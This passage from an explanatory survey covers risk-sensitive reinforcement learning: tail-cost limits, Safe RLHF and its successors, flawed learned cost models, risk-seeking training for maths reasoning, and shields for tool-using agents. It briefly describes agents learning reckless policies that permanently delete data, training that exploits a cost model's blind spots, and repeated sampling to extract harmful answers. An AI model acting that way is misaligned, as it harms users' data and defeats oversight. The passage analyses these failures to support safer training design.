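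BCPPO, the method of Hou and colleagues, trains five critics to predict cost and penalises actions on which they disagree. Disagreement mostly reflects a lack of data, so the penalty can miss a rare danger if the critics have enough data to agree about it. The penalty also has no effect while the multiplier on mean cost is zero, and on the Ant robot the multiplier was above zero in only 0.1 per cent of recorded updates. On Hopper, BCPPO's tail cost was 0.013 per step and CPO's was 0.015, but CPO earned about three times as much reward. Hou and colleagues state that the penalty does not guarantee safety.

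Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, do offer one, for agents that plan by simulating many possible futures. With a single cost, the true CVaR is within ε of the limit with probability 1 − δ if the estimated CVaR meets the limit and the search has visited each decision point at least

4 ln(2/δ)/(α²ε²)

times. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 148,000 visits to each point. With α = 0.01 it is about 14.8 million. A second version adds a safety margin for errors in the agent's model, which shrinks as the number of visits grows.

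### What each family leaves open

Limiting the tail of the cost, even perfectly, controls only the risks that the cost signal counts. If the delivery robot's cost is the number of prohibited steps, its CVaR on the crowd route is zero at every α because that route has no prohibited steps. The table applies the same check to the main families of algorithms.

| Family | Risk it addresses | Guarantee | What it needs | Risk it leaves open |
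|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus variance | Outcome variance | Convergence to a local optimum | A penalty weight | Rare ruin, and violations that don't affect reward |
| Entropic risk | Variance and bad returns | An exact optimum with known probabilities and no discounting | A β that suits the units of reward | Violations that don't affect reward |
| CVaR of the return | Tail risk | Convergence to a local optimum | Enough bad runs | Disasters much rarer than α, and violations that don't affect reward |
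| Long-run growth | Ruin through compounding losses | The highest long-run growth if the transformed rewards are ergodic | The right transformation | Sudden destruction, and violations |
| Exploration with a way back | Ruin while learning | A chosen chance of getting back under each plan | A sound prior model | Hazards missing from the model, and variance |
| Asking a mentor | Ruin while learning | A chance of catastrophe that approaches the mentor's | A safe mentor and a good measure of similarity | The mentor's mistakes, and variance |
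| Lagrangian methods and CPO | High average cost | A limit on the mean, often only across all training policies or with a loose bound | A cost signal and a budget | Costly single runs, and ruin that the cost leaves out |
| Tail limits on cost | Runs with very high costs | Conditional bounds for some methods and none for others | Many costly runs or an assumption about the tail | Single runs over the limit, and ruin that the cost leaves out |
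| Budget in the state | High total cost in any run | Every run within budget if the penalty is infinite | A cost signal and a budget for each run | Violations during training, and ruin that the cost leaves out |
| Shields, barrier functions and reachability | Unsafe states at any step | Safety at every step, or with a chosen probability, if the model is right | A model, or samples of every action | Dangers that the rules leave out, and variance |

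## How do the three risks appear when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model that only answers questions can violate a constraint or occasionally give a terrible answer, but it can't reach ruin, because each prompt starts afresh. Ruin becomes possible when the model acts through tools, for example by deleting files or sending payments. Most published methods deal only with models that answer questions.

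### From text to states, actions and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt and the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so the environment adds no randomness. Returns vary only because prompts differ and the model chooses its tokens at random. The reward comes once, at the end. Many methods simplify this further by treating the whole response as one action.

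A program can score a maths answer by checking it. For open-ended questions, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns scores r that predict their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/[1 + exp(r_B − r_A)]

If response A scores 2 points more than response B, people should prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. The language model then learns to write responses with high scores. The objective also penalises the model for moving far from its starting behaviour, because maximising a learned score alone tends to make responses worse.

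### Safe RLHF and its limit on average harm

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal and also more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately on the two qualities. The workers agreed with each other on 69 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 67 per cent of safety comparisons, compared with 62 per cent when a single ranking covered both.

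The helpfulness rankings train a reward model and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model. Workers also label each response as safe or harmful, and the cost model learns to assign positive costs to harmful responses and negative costs to safe ones. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead and used Lagrangian updates to adjust how heavily cost counted against reward.

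The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small model, and attacked it between rounds to find new prompts that produced harmful answers. The share of test responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. Seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than the method did after one round. The fall over three rounds in this 2023 study combines the effects of the algorithm, the new prompts and the new labels.

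### What a low average can hide

A model with a harm rate of 2.45 per cent (an invented figure) could be nearly always safe or fail badly on a single subject.

| Prompts | Number | Harmful responses | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous subject | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Everything else | 9,600 | 45 | 0.47% |
| All | 10,000 | 245 | 2.45% |

If the share of prompts on the dangerous subject grew from 4 to 40 per cent, the overall rate would rise to about 20 per cent with no change in the model.

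An average of learned costs can hide even more. When costs can't be negative, a low average limits how bad the worst tenth of outcomes can be. But Safe RLHF gives safe responses negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, so the average is −2.5 and the model meets its limit even though half of its responses are harmful. They also trained a real model whose average cost started below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

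### Stronger limits

Peng and colleagues replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe response can no longer offset a harmful one. The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, which average 2.5. During training, the algorithm optimizes only for helpfulness on the safe responses in each batch and adds a penalty for cost on the unsafe ones. This reduced the number of unsafe responses in the experiment with the model that already met its limit on average cost.

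In theory, the new objective is equivalent to a limit on every response, but only if the penalty can grow without bound. A language model also normally gives every possible token some probability, so training can make a harmful response extremely unlikely but not impossible.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on the average but test whether the trained model meets it. They set some prompts aside, train on the rest with an extra safety margin, and then calculate an upper bound on the average cost from the reserved prompts:

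mean + t × standard deviation/√m

Here m is the number of test responses and t depends on the required confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model. Suppose the limit is 0, the mean cost is −0.1, the standard deviation is 3 and the required confidence is 90 per cent. The model passes with 4,000 responses, where the bound is about −0.04, but fails with 1,000, where it is about 0.02.

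In 30 trials with a small model, the algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit. If the trials were independent, that would be just enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below the permitted 10 per cent. But the trials resampled the same data, so the evidence is weaker. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training, and people trying to get round the safeguards have a strong incentive to send different ones.

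*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Suppose four responses from the reference model have costs of −6, −3, 0 and 4, and four from the new model have costs of −9, −8, −7 and 5. The average falls from −1.25 to −4.75, but the highest cost rises from 4 to 5, so the new model fails the comparison. A weakness of this method is that if the reference model produces some responses with very high costs, the new model can pass while producing equally bad ones.

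Similar limits can apply outside reinforcement learning. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, fine-tune models on example answers and limit the share of safety examples on which the model gets noticeably worse. They allow 5 per cent. Since a yes-or-no count gives training no direction to follow, they count each example as

max[1 + 10(x − 0.1), 0]

where x is the rise in the model's loss on an approved answer. A rise of 0.1 counts as one violation and a rise of 0.6 as six, so the limit is stricter than a simple count. The method changes a training step only if the step would move the model towards the limit too fast, much as a barrier function changes a robot's action. Entesari and Fazlyab report better results than existing defences on three models, but their guarantee assumes exact measurements and training uses noisy samples. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian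 Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while it writes.

### When the cost model is wrong

All the RLHF methods here rely on a learned cost model to detect harm. In Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 96 per cent of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85 per cent in the next two, after the researchers added prompts designed to defeat the model.

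Suppose a cost model correctly classifies 86 per cent of harmful responses and 86 per cent of safe ones. If 500 out of 10,000 responses are harmful, it misses 70 of them. Removing every response it flags would leave 8,240. The harm rate measured by the cost model would then be zero, while the true rate would be about 0.85 per cent.

Training can do worse than this filter because it makes responses with low predicted costs more common, including those whose costs the cost model underestimates. The cost model's accuracy on old responses may therefore not hold for new ones. Peng and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the language model close to its starting point. Dai and colleagues' figure of 2.45 per cent comes from human labels rather than the cost model's predictions, but the training that produced it relied on the cost model.

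A confidence test doesn't correct such errors. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee concerns the average cost that their cost model assigns, so a language model can pass with high confidence and still be harmful. They also train the cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and harmful labels that Dai and colleagues used. The predicted comparisons depend only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave the predictions unchanged. This training therefore doesn't fix zero as the boundary between safe and harmful, although their main test uses zero as the limit.

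### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary and colleagues address tail risk with a CVaR-based method that trains the model on the lowest-scoring share of each batch. Doing this from the start would leave few successful responses to learn from, so they begin with a model already trained on good text, use whole batches at first and then shrink the share steadily. For example, suppose training consists of 200 updates with 100 responses each. If the first 30 updates use full batches and the share then falls to its final value of 40 per cent at update 190, the model would learn from the worst 70 responses at update 110 and the worst 40 at the end.

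Chaudhary and colleagues simplify CVaR training by passing the selected responses to ordinary PPO instead of comparing each return with the value at risk.

The models had to continue film reviews positively and comments without toxicity. The table gives their average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher scores are better.

| Model and task | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
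|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| GPT-2, Jigsaw comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | −2.47 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The risk-averse models did best on every task. The film-review result for GPT-2 is uncertain because scores varied between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose slightly, from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. Reducing the final share from 40 to 20 per cent raised the average score over a wider set of prompts from 1.57 to 1.76, but raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

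These scores measure average behaviour on hard prompts, not the worst responses. A model could improve on this test and still give a terrible answer to one prompt in a thousand. Both models are also far smaller than current ones, and automatic classifiers did the scoring.

For much rarer failures, this kind of selection discards almost all of the model's responses. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a method that learns to produce low-scoring responses more often, which gives the model more examples of what to avoid during training. The right degree of caution may differ between uses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a single model whose risk level the operator can set after training.

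### Why reasoning models may seek risk

In mathematics, a wrong attempt does little harm if a program can check the answers and keep a correct one. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 40 per cent chance of solving each problem. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves more on average. With 32 independent attempts per problem, the first still solves half, while the second solves practically all of them. Researchers call the success rates with one and 32 attempts pass@1 and pass@32.

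Training for the average reward can narrow a model's range of solutions. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, found that several models trained with GRPO, a common algorithm for reasoning tasks, did worse than the untrained versions when each had more than 256 attempts. GRPO samples several answers to a problem and compares each reward with their average. Jiang and colleagues instead maximise

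(1/β) log E[exp(βr)]

This is the entropic score with its sign reversed, so a positive β favours unusually good outcomes. As β grows, the score moves from the average reward towards the highest. The weights below are for 16 attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Correct attempts | Answer | Ordinary weight | Weight with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | Correct | 0.94 | 2.14 |
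| 1 of 16 | Wrong | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| 15 of 16 | Correct | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 15 of 16 | Wrong | −0.94 | −0.43 |

A rare success on a hard problem has more than twice its usual influence, and a rare mistake on an easy problem has less than half its usual influence.

Jiang and colleagues compared their method, RS-GRPO, with others, including one that rewards success within k attempts, from *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The table gives average success rates over six sets of maths problems for two sizes of the Qwen2.5-Math model.

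| Training | 1.5B, pass@1 | 1.5B, pass@32 | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 30.5% | 4.9% | 28.7% |
| GRPO | 21.4% | 37.5% | 26.6% | 45.3% |
| Pass@k Training | 20.9% | 41.2% | 26.3% | 49.8% |
| RS-GRPO | 21.3% | 42.0% | 28.6% | 48.3% |

Seeking risk therefore did little or no harm to single-attempt accuracy here, and the larger model gained 2 points. A method by Walder and Karkhanis did much worse, with a pass@1 of 16.7 per cent on the smaller model. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the method not penalising wrong answers.

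Some new mistakes don't show up in the averages. With the larger model, 8 per cent of problems went from never solved to sometimes solved, and 3 per cent went the other way. But 3 per cent of problems that GRPO always solved were solved less reliably, while only 1 per cent became always solved. A user who gets one answer and can't check it may prefer the model trained with GRPO.

However, repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting a harmful answer. If a model gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time, someone who wants that answer has about a 28 per cent chance of getting it within 32 independent attempts.

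### Answers that can be discarded and actions that can't

A system can check a language model's answer before anyone relies on it. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) describes a method that limits the probability of false statements among the answers the system accepts, and identifies questions for which it can't meet the limit. The model may still produce false answers, but the system can discard them.

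An agent with tools can do damage before any such check. Suppose it attempts a task eight times and keeps the best result, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of permanently deleting someone's data. The chance that at least one attempt deletes something is about 8 per cent, and discarding that attempt's output doesn't restore the data. A reward based only on the best attempt would not account for the loss.

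Training can hide the difference between a permanent loss and an ordinary failure if the environment restores every file after each episode. Suppose a careful policy completes 90 per cent of tasks and never deletes anything by mistake, while a reckless one completes 92 per cent but permanently deletes data in 1 per cent. With a reward of 1 for each completed task, the agent learns the reckless policy, because a deletion reduces its reward no more than a wrong answer does. Over 1,000 real tasks, that policy would on average complete 20 more tasks than the careful one and cause about ten permanent losses.

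An agent may ruin itself by deleting its own access credentials. But it may keep earning reward as before after deleting a customer's records, so the operator needs a separate cost or rule for that harm. Dai and colleagues designed Safe RLHF for conversations with a single exchange, so it doesn't settle how to set such limits over a series of actions.

The operator can instead put a shield between the agent and its tools. The shield could block a deletion, move the files to a backup or require a person's approval. It only has to check commands that affect something outside the conversation, not every token. But it has to identify which commands are irreversible, and the same command can be harmless in a temporary folder and disastrous in a live database.
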